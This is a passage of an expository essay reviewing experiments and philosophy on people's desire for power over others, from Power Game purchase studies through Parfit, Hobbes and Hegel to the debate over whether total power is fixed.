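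Each participant, though, counts in these percentages only towards the explanation that fits best, so someone who strongly dislikes interference and mildly enjoys power would count towards interference. The experimenters also assigned at random which result each player would favour, so a winning bidder who settled the other player's earnings was acting on an assigned preference, which may be less satisfying than acting on one's own. The auction is good evidence that interference aversion is the stronger motive when both are present, but a taste for power would be easier to find where nobody can interfere with the buyer.

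### The Power Game

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017) uses a Power Game in which only player A makes decisions, so player B can never affect what A earns. In each round of the first part, A is offered the right to set B's payoff at a given price. If A refuses, both players get $12.30. If A accepts, A gets $12.30 minus the price and can set B's payoff anywhere from $0 to $16.30. The ten prices ranged from −$0.25, a bonus for choosing B's payoff, to $2. All 288 students made decisions as player A, knowing that these would count only if they turned out to be A.

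Player A knows what A will earn either way, so wanting control over one's own income is no reason to pay. A might still pay out of generosity or spite, and Pikulina and Tergiman added the second part of the game to detect this. Suppose A pays $1 in the first part and gives B nothing, leaving A with $11.30 and B with $0. In the second part, A must choose between that same result and $12.30 each. If A thought it worth a dollar to leave B with nothing, A should give up the dollar again. But A has no reason to do so if A only wanted to be the one deciding, because the payoffs are now fixed in advance and the dollar no longer buys the right to set B's payoff.

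If A refused a price in the first part, A later chose between $12.30 each and a result in which A gave up that price and B gained twice as much. Generous people could therefore show their generosity even if they hadn't wanted to do the choosing.

Pikulina and Tergiman then compared the highest prices that each student accepted in the two parts. They focused on the 178 students who accepted every price up to some level and refused every price above it.

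| What the student appears to care about | Highest price, first part | Highest price, second part | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | 0 | 0 | 47.8% |
| Likes power | Above 0 | 0 | 27.5% |
| What B gets | Above 0 | The same | 11.2% |
| What B gets, and likes power | Above 0 | Above 0 but lower | 4.5% |
| What B gets, and dislikes power | Any | Above 0 and higher | 3.4% |
| Dislikes power | Below 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
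| Unclassified | Any | Below 0 | 5.1% |

About 28% of the students therefore liked power without caring what B got. Pikulina and Tergiman report that about 36% have preferences for power in some form, but this includes 4% who dislike it, leaving 32% who value it. These numbers come from the August 2019 version of the paper, and the abstract of the published article, *Preferences for power* (2020), reports the same conclusions. The share who liked only power was 25.3% when the researchers included students whose choices were less orderly.

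The students who liked only power were willing to pay $1.08 on average, but few of them were close to that average. Almost a third would pay no more than 25 cents, perhaps out of curiosity. More than half, or about 14% of all the orderly students, would pay at least $1.25, a tenth of what they could otherwise have earned. Some of these would have paid more than $2 if the experimenters had asked, so the true average is probably higher.

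The buyers' choices in the first part do not seem to have been mistakes that they noticed before the second. When the students played the first part again after the second, 82% of those who had liked only power fell into the same class. They were also no more likely than the other students to say that something about the experiment had confused them.

### What the buyers did with their power

Nearly all the students who cared what B got always gave B the full $16.30. Those who liked only power gave $9.91 on average, and their gifts covered almost the whole range the rules allowed. When they played the first part again, only 32% of them gave exactly the same amounts as before. They apparently wanted to decide B's payoff without having any particular payoff in mind.

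This behaviour affects the total amount of money. If A doesn't buy power, the two players get $24.60 between them. If A pays $1 for it, they get $27.60 when A gives B the maximum and $11.30 when A gives B nothing. Compared with not buying, the purchase of power is therefore positive-sum in dollars if A gives B more than $13.30, and negative-sum if A gives B less.

At that price, a gift of $9.91 would bring the total to $21.21, which is $3.39 less than if A had not bought. This total leaves out any enjoyment A got from choosing. If A valued the choice at $1.08 and a dollar counts equally for both players, A is 8 cents better off after paying the dollar and B is $2.39 worse off, so the pair still loses $2.31.

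Pikulina and Tergiman conclude that welfare is likely to fall when people who enjoy power allocate resources. This conclusion depends partly on the range of payoffs in their experiment. B's payoff could rise by only $4 above the starting point but could fall by $12.30, so somebody who chose at random would give B $8.15 on average. The students who liked only power gave slightly more than that. Carelessness is enough to explain most of the harm. If B could have gained as much as B could lose, the same carelessness might not have lowered B's average payoff.

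The students who liked only power were not generous either. When Pikulina and Tergiman offered them fixed pairs of payoffs unrelated to their earlier decisions, they behaved much like students who cared only about their own money. In one choice, giving up $2.20 would have raised the other player's payoff by $7.20. Among those who liked only power, 92% kept the $2.20, compared with 86% of those who cared only about their own money and 29% of those who cared about the other player's payoff.

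### A charity, a computer and a smaller menu

People may like having options of any kind, including options that give them no power over a person. To test this, Pikulina and Tergiman replaced player B with a charity and kept everything else the same. Only 4% of the orderly participants (two of 50) paid for the choice without also caring about the result, compared with 27.5% when player B was involved. This is a large drop, even allowing for the small numbers in the charity version.

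The drop is hard to interpret because people may care more about what a charity gets than about what an anonymous student gets. Anyone who did would count as caring about the result, and so would leave the group that likes only power, however much they enjoyed choosing. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people like a long menu whatever is on it.

In another version, paying meant that a computer picked B's payoff at random from the same range. Only one of 47 orderly participants appeared to like only power. Buyers in the original game therefore weren't paying just to make B's payoff unpredictable. In a third version, B could get at most $12.30, so A could not be generous. About 21% still liked only power, a share statistically indistinguishable from the original, but they would pay just $0.60 on average. People who enjoy power seem to enjoy it less when they have fewer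 options.

Pikulina and Tergiman use the computer version to explain why other researchers had found so little taste for power. They point out that a bidder in Neri and Rommeswinkel's auction could affect the other player's payoff only with some probability. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux studied a similar situation in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020). Pikulina and Tergiman report that, in an earlier version of that work, participants would not pay for a merely probabilistic effect on others. The results are consistent if people value deciding what someone gets but don't value a chance of affecting it.

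This explanation is helpful but incomplete. Once the computer makes the draw, what B gets no longer depends on what A prefers, so by Neri and Rommeswinkel's definition A has bought hardly any power. In the auction, a successful bidder did get power, and the only uncertainty was whether the bid would succeed. The auction also offered protection from the other player, which A never needs in the Power Game. It would not be surprising if most people cared more about that protection than about power, and a sizeable minority still paid for power when they needed no protection.

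### Paying to choose between equally good options

Player A in the Power Game always has some power over B, because even refusing to pay determines what B gets, so Pikulina and Tergiman were measuring the value of having more power. To support their assumption that a wider range of payoffs gives more power, they asked 102 other people to rate how powerful imaginary decision-makers were. On a five-point scale, a chief executive who varied the rewards for employees' proposals scored 4.04, and one who gave everyone the same reward scored 2.66. But a professor who gave marks out of 100 seemed no more powerful than one who only passed or failed students.

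In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) compared having power with having none. They offered each participant a choice between two results that the participant liked equally, so that the participant had no stake in which was chosen.

The first step is to find those results. Participants choose repeatedly between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One option gives both strangers 2,000 points. The other gives one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that a computer program adjusts after each choice. If someone chooses the equal option whenever the second stranger would get less than 2,000, and the unequal option whenever the second stranger would get more, the program records 3,000 and 2,000 as exactly as good to that person as 2,000 each.

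To decide which amounts to offer, the program assumes that a participant values a division of *x*₁ and *x*₂ points at

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − γ|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

where γ measures how much the participant dislikes inequality. The equal division is worth 4,000. For the person just described, the unequal one is worth 5,000 − 1,000γ, so γ must be 1. Someone who cared only about the total would have a γ of 0 and would be indifferent when the strangers got 3,000 and 1,000. The formula matters little for consistent participants, because their own choices reveal where they switch.

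In the second step, participants have 2,000 points of their own and face two new strangers. They can decide between the two options, which they consider equally good, or let another participant, the delegate, decide. The price of deciding varies from round to round and is sometimes negative, in which case they receive a bonus for deciding. Apart from this price, the choice doesn't affect their own earnings, so participants who pay to decide appear to value deciding itself.

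Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico. Of the 1,514 for whom they could find a point of indifference, 41.4% would give up points to keep the decision, 18.8% would give up points to avoid it, and 39.8% would give up none either way. Those who wanted the decision would give up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points, and those who wanted to avoid it would give up 4.7%. The net average across all 1,514 was 2.5% in favour of deciding. Men and women did not differ.

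The method depends on participants being truly indifferent between the options. If a participant slightly preferred one, they might keep the decision to get that option, and the researchers would mistake an ordinary preference for a taste for power. About a third of the participants made at least one inconsistent choice in the first step, so Gomez-Martinez and Herz also ran every analysis on the 1,005 who made none. For a perfectly consistent participant, the program could locate the point of indifference to within about 10 points. An error of that size could explain somebody paying 164 points (8.2%) only if they valued a stranger's points many times more than their own.

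Even if their preferences were measured perfectly, people who like two options equally today may want to keep the decision in case they later prefer one. The decision would then be useful to them. The short time between the two steps makes this less likely.

People who would pay more for the decision also tended to put less weight on equality between strangers. They scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of support for hierarchy between groups. They were also more conservative, less favourable to democracy, and more favourable to rule by a strong leader or the army. These associations remained when Gomez-Martinez and Herz accounted for income, education and the main personality traits. Random errors should not predict opinions of military rule, so the associations give some reassurance that the payments measure a real difference between people. They are only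 correlations, however, and most people who would pay for the decision need not be authoritarians.

### Power that buyers leave unused

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, adapted the Power Game to let player A choose how much power to buy. Both players again start with $12.30. A may spend up to $2, and each dollar widens the range within which A can change B's earnings. In one round, a dollar lets A raise or lower B's earnings by up to $2. In other rounds, A can only raise them, or only lower them, and the range widens by a different amount.

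The terms of each round also determine whether spending on power can increase A and B's combined earnings. If each dollar A spends lets A add at most 50 cents to B's earnings, the total must fall even when A is as generous as possible. If the limit is one dollar, a fully generous A leaves the total at $24.60. If it is two dollars, the total can rise.

Gidseg found that participants often bought more power over another person's earnings than they used, and took this as evidence that they valued the extra options for their own sake. Suppose that each dollar A spends allows A to add up to $2 to B's earnings. A could then add $1 by spending 50 cents. If A spends a dollar and still adds only $1, the other 50 cents bought options that A didn't use.

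Gidseg also ran a Points Game with the same rules and prices, except that A could change only B's points. The points were worth nothing and were just shown beside B's earnings at the end. Many participants bought as much power in this game as in the one with money. In a further set of choices, participants often turned down the same payoffs they had earlier paid to produce, much as they had in the second part of the Power Game.

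Gidseg sorted participants into four types by what they did in the eleven rounds with money:

| Type | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | Raised B's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% |
| Benevolent | Raised B's earnings at least once and never lowered them | 28% |
| Selfish | Bought power in one round at most | 24% |
| Malevolent | Lowered B's earnings at least once and never raised them | 10% |

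The names of the types describe behavior and can mislead about motives. Benevolent participants bought as much power over worthless points as over money, so helping B cannot have been their only reason for buying. Some malevolent participants may have reduced B's earnings because they disliked inequality, since paying for power had left them poorer than B. The selfish participants never harmed B, and the roughly one third of them who bought power once used it to raise B's earnings.

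Capricious participants most resemble the students who gave erratically in the Power Game. They bought the most unused power, yet on average they left B slightly better off. Because Gidseg's rounds, taken together, gave equal room for raising and lowering B's earnings, this result supports the suspicion that the low gifts in the Power Game were due in good part to its lopsided range.

Gidseg also tested whether people want others to know about their power. Some participants knew that B would later see the instructions and A's decision, while others knew that B would learn only that somebody had influenced the payment. This made no difference to how A behaved. Authoritarian attitudes did not reliably predict spending either. This seems to conflict with Gomez-Martinez and Herz, but they asked about systems of government, whereas Gidseg asked which traits matter most in a child. People who wanted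 to help B also spent money on power in Gidseg's game, which may be why more agreeable participants tended to spend more.

### Why the studies disagree about people who dislike power

Nearly a fifth of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants would pay to avoid power. In the Power Game, about 4% would, and Gidseg found that such people were very rare. Differences in method can explain much of this gap.

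Pikulina and Tergiman offered only one negative price, a payment of 25 cents for taking power, so only students who disliked power enough to turn the money down revealed their dislike. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants could show a dislike by giving up as little as 10 points, or less than a penny. The typical dislike was worth 94 points, about 8 pence, so in cash terms most participants who disliked power would probably have accepted 25 cents to choose.

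Gidseg's game paid no bonus for taking power, so someone who disliked power could buy none and look the same as someone who didn't care. Gidseg could identify a dislike of power only if a participant who had bought none later gave up a dollar to raise B's earnings when the payoffs were fixed. This test would not detect people who dislike power but aren't that generous.

The decisions also differed in how unpleasant they were. A student who took the 25 cents in the Power Game could still give B $12.30 and harm nobody. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants had to choose between treating two strangers equally and favouring one of them, though they could avoid the choice by leaving it to a delegate. Many people would happily hand out bonuses but would rather not decide which of two people gets the smaller one.

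Some of the negative values may also be errors. If all of them were, and errors were equally likely in either direction, about 19 of the 41 percentage points with positive values would be errors too, leaving around 23% who truly value power. This estimate is pessimistic, since some people surely do dislike deciding how strangers fare. Another cautious assumption, that none of the 286 people without a point of indifference valued power, gives 35% of everyone recruited. Taking these figures with the Power Game's 32%, a reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and two fifths of people in these samples would pay something for power over others that brought them nothing else. The samples are students at one American university and people who take online surveys for money. The proportion among people who seek high office could be very different.

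### What else the buyers might want

The three experiments in which participants bought power directly have different strengths, so an objection to one does not always affect the others.

| Other reason to pay | Pikulina and Tergiman | Gomez-Martinez and Herz | Gidseg |
|---|---|---|---|
| To control one's own earnings | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| To bring about a result one prefers | Same payoffs offered again as fixed pairs | Options the participant likes equally | Fixed pairs and worthless points |
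| To be seen as kind or important | B cannot tell what A did | Choice is private | Varied what B knew, with no effect |
| To have something to choose | Charity version | Not tested | Not tested |
| To avoid boredom | Non-buyers also had a task | Not tested | Not tested |

The most serious remaining alternative to a desire for power is that people like choosing for its own sake. This could explain everything that Gomez-Martinez and Herz found, because their participants might have paid just as readily to choose between two equally good colours for a stranger's pen. The Points Game strengthens this worry. Gidseg's participants paid to control a number that did nothing for B, which could mean that they wanted power even without consequences, or that they enjoyed moving a number up and down. Control over worthless points barely counts as power over anyone, since it hardly changes what the other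 person gets. The charity version of the Power Game is the best evidence that the other person matters, and it would be worth repeating with more people and a recipient that buyers don't care about, such as a university administrative office.

Pikulina and Tergiman did more than most experimenters to address the possibility that people pay for power because they are bored. Students who refused to pay had to type a few characters, so that everyone had something to do. In an earlier version of the experiment with 292 students, a substantial share paid for power even though those who refused got to choose their own payoff, which is unlikely to have bored them.

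The average person who wanted to decide in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment would pay only about 14 pence, and the average student who liked only power in the Power Game would pay about a dollar. Somebody might spend that much to make an hour in a laboratory more interesting, yet never give up a tenth of a salary to control other people. But the power was small too, since it covered one decision about one payment to strangers whom the buyer would never meet. Bartling and colleagues found that people valued decision rights more when the stakes were higher, but those rights also gave people control over their own earnings, so we can't tell from this finding how a taste for power alone would grow.

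None of the three experiments gave the recipient anything to do. This ruled out bargaining, gratitude and fear of revenge, which would have made the payments hard to interpret. But it also limited the buyers' power to deciding what someone gets. They never made anyone do something, as Dahl's definition of power requires, and never overcame resistance, which was central to Weber's. People with a strong dominance motive might pay more for power over someone who objects, while people who enjoy setting a silent stranger's pay might lose interest if the stranger could argue, work less hard or leave.

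## Whether seeking power over others defeats itself

The people who bought power in those experiments got what they paid for because the people under their control couldn't object. Outside the laboratory, someone who wants to control colleagues, neighbours or a country has to deal with people who can refuse, leave or fight back. Many writers have thought such a person is bound to be disappointed. Some say the pursuit of power never ends, or that forced obedience is worthless. Others expect the victims to unite against their master, or the master to end up miserable. These claims concern different kinds of failure, and some are much better supported than others.

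### What it means for an aim to defeat itself

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes ways in which a theory about what people should try to achieve can defeat itself. A theory is *indirectly individually self-defeating* if someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. It is *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, each of them is certain to do worse by his own aims than if nobody had followed it. These definitions also fit the aim of having as much power over others as possible.

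If a person really does choose the option that gives her the most power, out of those open to her, that choice can't leave her with less than she could have had. Parfit makes the same point about self-interest. So anyone who thinks that seeking power backfires must mean either that seekers make mistakes, or that being the kind of person who wants power is a disadvantage.

Parfit sets mistakes aside when judging whether an aim defeats itself. In his view, a man who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, and often gets caught, shows only that he is bad at pursuing his own interests. But mistakes matter to anyone who wants to know what happens to power-seekers. If most bullies misjudge how much people will put up with, bullying fails in practice.

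Parfit uses an example to show how a desire can leave someone worse off even if he makes no mistake. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. He promises to pay her a large reward when they reach his home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so the stranger can tell that he won't pay, and she drives on. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

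A politician whose desire for control is obvious could be stuck in the same way. Suppose she needs three colleagues' votes to become party leader, and promises to let each of them run their own department. If they can see that she will take back control as soon as she has the job, they will vote for somebody else. If she had cared less about control, she would have got the job and the extra control that comes with it. A politician who hides her ambition well doesn't have this problem, though.

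### Hobbes and power that has to grow

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He argues that even a man who is content with moderate power, and expects no greater pleasure from having more, must acquire more because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has.

In this chapter, Hobbes counts riches and honour as power, as well as command, so a farmer who buys a second field in case the first one fails is also seeking power. Hobbes describes happiness as a continual progress from one desire to the next, with no final aim that would put the mind at rest, so he does not regard restless desire as a failure.

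His own example suggests that the pursuit of security can end. Kings, who have the most power, secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done so, some want fame from new conquests, but others want ease and sensual pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. A king who mainly wants praise for his poetry has stopped trying to increase his power over others, at least for a while.

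Whether the pursuit of power ends depends on what people need to feel safe. Suppose two neighbouring lords have ten guards each, and each feels safe only with at least two more than the other. If one hires two, the other hires four to feel safe again, and they never both feel safe at once. If strong walls let each feel safe with half as many guards as his neighbour, neither would hire anybody. The lords escalate because each assumes that safety requires superiority, and they would do so even if neither loved power. Lammers and colleagues' finding that autonomy reduces the desire for power fits this reading, since people who want power for protection should want less of it once others can't interfere with them.

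Hobbes's argument therefore works best as a claim about groups. Parfit discusses a modern case, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. If only one secretly develops new weapons, it may later be able to dictate to the other. If both do, they remain equal, but they have spent a great deal and are less secure. Many people therefore regard the arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with secret development as defection.

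Parfit doubts that the real arms race fitted this description for long. The reasoning may apply to secret research. But each country could see what the other deployed, and they faced similar decisions repeatedly, so restraint by one might have led to restraint by the other. He thinks true dilemmas of this kind are much more common among large numbers of people, where one person's choice hardly affects what most of the others do.

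The arms race leaves both countries poorer and less safe, but neither loses power over the other, since they are equal whether both arm or neither does. More generally, people who want only to outrank one another can't all do worse, because when one person falls in the ranking, someone else rises. Everyone can lose power over decisions, however. Suppose the two partners in the firm described earlier can each claim authority over all its decisions or only half of them. If both claim everything, they quarrel, and most matters never get settled. The table shows the share of decisions each partner settles in an invented example.

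| | B claims half | B claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| A claims half | A 50%, B 50% | A 0%, B 100% |
| A claims everything | A 100%, B 0% | A 20%, B 20% |

Whatever B does, A settles more decisions by claiming everything, and the same is true for B. When both claim everything, each settles 20% of decisions instead of 50%. Both lose power by successfully pursuing it, so the case meets Parfit's collective definition of self-defeat.

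This is the most defensible version of the claim, but it holds only when fighting over control destroys some of that control. If the quarrel instead left one partner in charge of everything, and each was equally likely to win, each would make half the decisions on average, the same as if they had shared control.

### Respect that comes from fear

G. W. F. Hegel, in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), described two people who each want the other to recognise them as a free and independent being. They fight, and one of them comes to fear death more than he wants recognition, so he submits and becomes the other's servant. The master is then recognised only by someone he does not regard as an equal, which can't give him what he fought for. The servant gains a surer sense of himself through his work.

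Interpreters disagree about what Hegel's story represents, and he did not intend it as a prediction of how employers feel about their staff. As an argument about motives, it applies to people who try to get respect by force, and much less to people who simply want to decide what others do or get. The buyers in the Power Game paid even though player B could not tell what they had done, so they can't have been paying for B's recognition. A master may also care more about what other masters think, as when a landowner finds his tenants' flattery worthless but still enjoys a neighbouring landowner's envy.

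The argument also assumes that frightening people does not earn their respect. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how strangers form hierarchies that can test this assumption. The researchers put 191 students into 36 single-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if the ranking scored well.

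Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", which measured dominance, and "I respect and admire him/her", which measured prestige. Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses watched recordings and also rated the students. The table shows how strongly the students' dominance and prestige scores correlated with other measures.

| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
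|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by the group | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking, rated by the group | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Success in making friends and allies, rated by observers | −0.18 | 0.38 |

The correlation between dominance and prestige was 0.01, so students whom the others feared were no more respected than anyone else. This supports Hegel's assumption, but the feared students were no less respected either. They had influence without being liked, which would largely have satisfied someone who wanted only influence.

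### When subordinates push back

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that foraging bands stay roughly equal because their members act to keep them that way. When one man starts giving orders, the others may mock him, ignore him, move away from him or, in extreme cases, kill him. If Boehm is right, a forager who tries to dominate can end up with less say than if he had never tried, so his aim is indirectly self-defeating in Parfit's sense. Cheng and colleagues cite Boehm's work for the weaker claim that even the most egalitarian foragers differ in rank, and that their norms only partly suppress these differences.

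Such resistance works only where people can notice the attempt, agree on a response and carry it out without losing too much. Foragers who own little can walk away from a bully more easily than an employee with a mortgage can. If Boehm is right, the scarcity of tyrants is also weak evidence that few people want to be one, since foragers would not need to punish domination if nobody were tempted by it.

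In the student groups, the benefits of intimidation outweighed any resistance it provoked, but they were smaller than they looked. To measure actual influence, Cheng and colleagues added up how many places each item differed between a student's private ranking and the group's final one. The average total was 38 places. A correlation of 0.17 means that a student one standard deviation more feared than average ended up only about two places closer to the group's ranking. Students who happened to agree with the others from the start also count as influential on this measure.

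A more serious limitation is that the dominance score measured how much fear a student actually caused. Cheng and colleagues chose this measure deliberately. In earlier experiments by Cecilia Ridgeway, an actor who behaved in a domineering way gained no influence when the others resisted. Cheng and colleagues regarded these as failed attempts at coercion, which could not show whether coercion works. That is reasonable if the question is whether frightening people brings influence, but the failures also matter to someone deciding whether to try it. Twenty minutes is also very little time for resentment to build or for allies to find each other.

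Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, covered a much longer period. They found former students who had taken personality tests at American universities and asked about their power at work about 14 years after the tests. Their measure of power combined influence over decisions, control over subordinates and rank in the organisation. In the first of two studies, 457 people described their own power. In the second, 540 co-workers also rated the power and behaviour of 214 other participants.

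Disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, made almost no difference to how much power people had. People one standard deviation more disagreeable had 0.05 standard deviations more power in the first study (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.02 more in the second (−0.12 to 0.15). Extraversion predicted about a quarter of a standard deviation more power in both studies. The results for disagreeableness were much the same for men and women, and in more and less combative workplaces.

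The second study suggests why. Co-workers rated people who intimidated others as somewhat more powerful (a correlation of 0.21), but power correlated more strongly with caring about others' well-being (0.36), doing one's job well (0.45) and building alliances with influential people (0.49). Disagreeable people intimidated others more and cared about them less. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the intimidation raised their power by 0.11 standard deviations and caring less lowered it by 0.16, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, and some people may have become intimidating after they were promoted.

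The main result suggests that nastiness neither gets people ahead nor holds them back. In the first study, the confidence interval allows for at most a tiny penalty. However, disagreeableness is not the same as a desire for control, since a cold and quarrelsome person may mostly want to be left alone. The closest evidence on the desire itself is Suessenbach and colleagues' finding that the leadership motive independently predicted rank at work, but the dominance motive did not. Wanting to coerce people apparently brings no advantage of its own, but this finding doesn't show that it defeats itself.

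### Whether power makes its holder content

Unhappiness defeats the pursuit of power only for people who expected power to make them feel better. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books should be as good as possible, and who works so hard that she collapses and becomes depressed. If happiness is what makes a life go well, working that hard is worse for her, although a much weaker desire would leave her bored and even worse off. If a life goes well when a person's desires are fulfilled, her exhaustion may be worth it. On that view, power may also be worth it for somebody who wanted above all to rule, even if they now sleep badly and trust nobody.

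It isn't clear that power makes people miserable. In *The Good Life of the Powerful* (2013), Yona Kifer and colleagues reported an experiment and four surveys, which covered life in general, work, romantic relationships and friendships. People who felt powerful reported greater well-being, which the researchers attributed to feeling authentic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Helps You Live the Good Life by Bringing You Closer to Your True Self*, they reasoned that powerful people can live in line with their own desires and inclinations. This largely describes autonomy. A self-employed translator with no boss could feel the same way, so the finding doesn't show that controlling others makes people happier.

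Bless and Granato (2018), in *Small and negligible?*, used a measure closer to power over others, the number of people each respondent in a representative national survey supervised at work. This number had a very small relation to satisfaction with life and work. It is a rough guide to power, since a supervisor with thirty staff may have less say over them than a business owner has over two. Still, if controlling other people reliably made someone very unhappy or very happy, some sign of it should have appeared in the survey.

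Having power and craving it may have different effects. In studies from 1993 and 1996, the psychologists Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan asked people how much they cared about various goals. Those who gave more weight to wealth relative to goals such as close relationships and helping the community tended to report lower well-being, and the same was true of fame and good looks in the later work. Power over others was not one of the goals, so the comparison is only suggestive. The link may also arise because unhappy people turn to money and fame. If the craving for power is similar, wanting power badly could make a person worse off even if having it does not.

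### Why the motive can be common in high office

A desire for control over others can reduce a candidate's chances and still be common among the winners. Imagine a party with 2,000 members, 200 of whom badly want such control. Of these, 160 stand for office and eight (5%) win. Of the other 1,800, only 90 stand and nine (10%) win. The members who want control are half as likely to win when they stand, and make up only a tenth of the party, yet they hold eight of its 17 offices. Suessenbach and colleagues note that leadership depends partly on who claims it, as well as on whom a group will accept.

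Domineering behaviour may also be a gamble. Suppose that, of 100 bullying managers, ten reach the top of a ten-rung ladder and 90 stay on the bottom rung, while 100 cooperative managers all reach the third rung. The bullies do worse on average, at 1.9 rungs, but everyone at the top is a bully. Anderson and colleagues' correlations describe average outcomes, so they would not show whether domineering behaviour widened the spread of careers without changing the average.

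Whether seeking dominance helps someone probably also depends on the person and the times. Suessenbach and colleagues argue that a strong dominance motive would have harmed ancestors too weak to make credible threats, because they would have wasted energy on failed attempts and got hurt. It could have helped stronger ancestors. They also cite research in which people preferred dominant leaders in war or crisis and cooperative ones in peacetime. A dominance motive that usually hinders a career could therefore help a few people a great deal at the right time.

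Domineering officeholders may not have been domineering when they started. Anderson and colleagues suggest that power may have made some chief executives and politicians nasty, and cite earlier evidence that power fosters such behaviour. They also write that "Nasty individuals reach the top just as often as nice individuals", but this goes further than their data, since their participants were about 38 on average and most still had years in which to rise or fall. The participants were also not competing for votes. Anderson cautioned that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, although he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies too (Medical Xpress, 2020).

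The studies also leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power. A manager who controls pay and promotions can punish the first employee who complains, and the others may then keep quiet. Resistance of the kind Boehm described is therefore likely to be less effective against people who already have plenty of power than against those still trying to gain it.

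## The dispute in political theory over whether total power is fixed

When a manager frightens her staff out of complaining, she gains power over them and they lose some power to act. One old view is that such gains and losses are always equal, so the total amount of power never changes. Read finds this view in Thucydides, in some ancient Chinese philosophers and in traditional Javanese political thought, which, according to Benedict Anderson, held that the universe contained a constant quantity of power.

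Few people would say that the total is fixed for every kind of power to act. A farmer who learns to drain a marsh can do more than before without reducing what anyone else can do. The philosopher Peter Morriss, who treats power purely as ability, therefore held that power itself is never constant-sum. But as Read points out, the question becomes serious only when we also ask how one person's power over others affects what those others can do.

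### Hobbes's two accounts of power

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes wrote that because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". If two men pull on opposite ends of a rope with strengths of 60 and 50, the stronger man's power is therefore 10. To get a fixed total, we have to count the weaker man's power as −10. The total is then zero however strong the two men become, because each man's power is his own strength minus the other's. This follows from the formula, so it isn't evidence that strength itself is in fixed supply.

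Eleven years later, in *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means of obtaining "some future apparent good". This definition doesn't mention anybody else. Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes*, asks how Hobbes could hold both views, and looks for the answer in what people want. Hobbes named gain, safety and glory as the three causes of quarrel among people without a government. Two farmers can both grow richer, and can both be safe if they make peace, but they cannot both have glory, which Hobbes defined as the pleasure of thinking one's power greater than a rival's. He thought, however, that people fight mainly to preserve themselves, and have to because nobody can trust anybody else to disarm. So one man's gain is another's loss mostly because of the conditions they live in.

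Under a government that people trust, total power should then no longer be fixed. Yet Hobbes also wrote that the power of subjects vanishes in the presence of their sovereign, even though he thought a monarch's strength came entirely from theirs. Read argues that this is because Hobbes modelled command on physical causation, which Hobbes thought runs in only one direction. On this view, when a moving ball pushes another, the second does nothing to the first. Likewise, a subject who carries out an order has no power in that relationship, although he may be far richer and safer than before he had a sovereign.

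Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, disagrees with readings that, like this one, treat the two books as sharing a single idea of power. In her example, two people race for an apple. If only speed matters, the slower runner's speed is useless. But the slower runner may have friends who will get in the faster runner's way, or enough money to buy the apple. Field argues that Hobbes had seen the importance of such help by the time he wrote *Leviathan*. He now counted friends and servants as power because they are "strengths united", and compared power to fame, which grows as it spreads. People attach themselves to someone who already has followers, which attracts still more.

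If Field is right, the best-known quotation in favour of a fixed total comes from a book whose author later changed his mind. His change of mind doesn't show that the total can grow. If my friends get me the apple by tripping up my rival, he loses what I gain. In Read's account of Machiavelli, the Senate and people of ancient Rome could gain power together only by conquering somebody else. An alliance that builds a flood wall is a better example of growth, because its members don't gain at someone else's expense.

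### States, wars and elections

The firmest modern defenders of the view that total power is fixed are Realists, scholars who explain world politics mainly by states' competition for security and power. Robert Gilpin wrote in 1975 that one state's gain in power "is by necessity another's loss". The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, had believed this about wealth as well. Gilpin accepted that two states can both grow richer, but held that their growth matters politically for how it changes their relative positions. John Mearsheimer likewise wrote in 2001 that each state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power.

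Shares always add up to 100%, so two equal rivals who both double their armies still have half each, even though each can now do twice as much damage. According to Read, Realists care about relative position because they think of a state's power, even in peacetime, as its chance of winning a future war. Two sides' chances of victory cannot add up to more than 1, so on this view one side can gain only if the other becomes less likely to win or a draw becomes less likely. Read thinks the argument deserves to be taken seriously, and it probably does for neighbours who expect to fight. It is much less persuasive for states that are unlikely to fight each other, such as Norway and Portugal.

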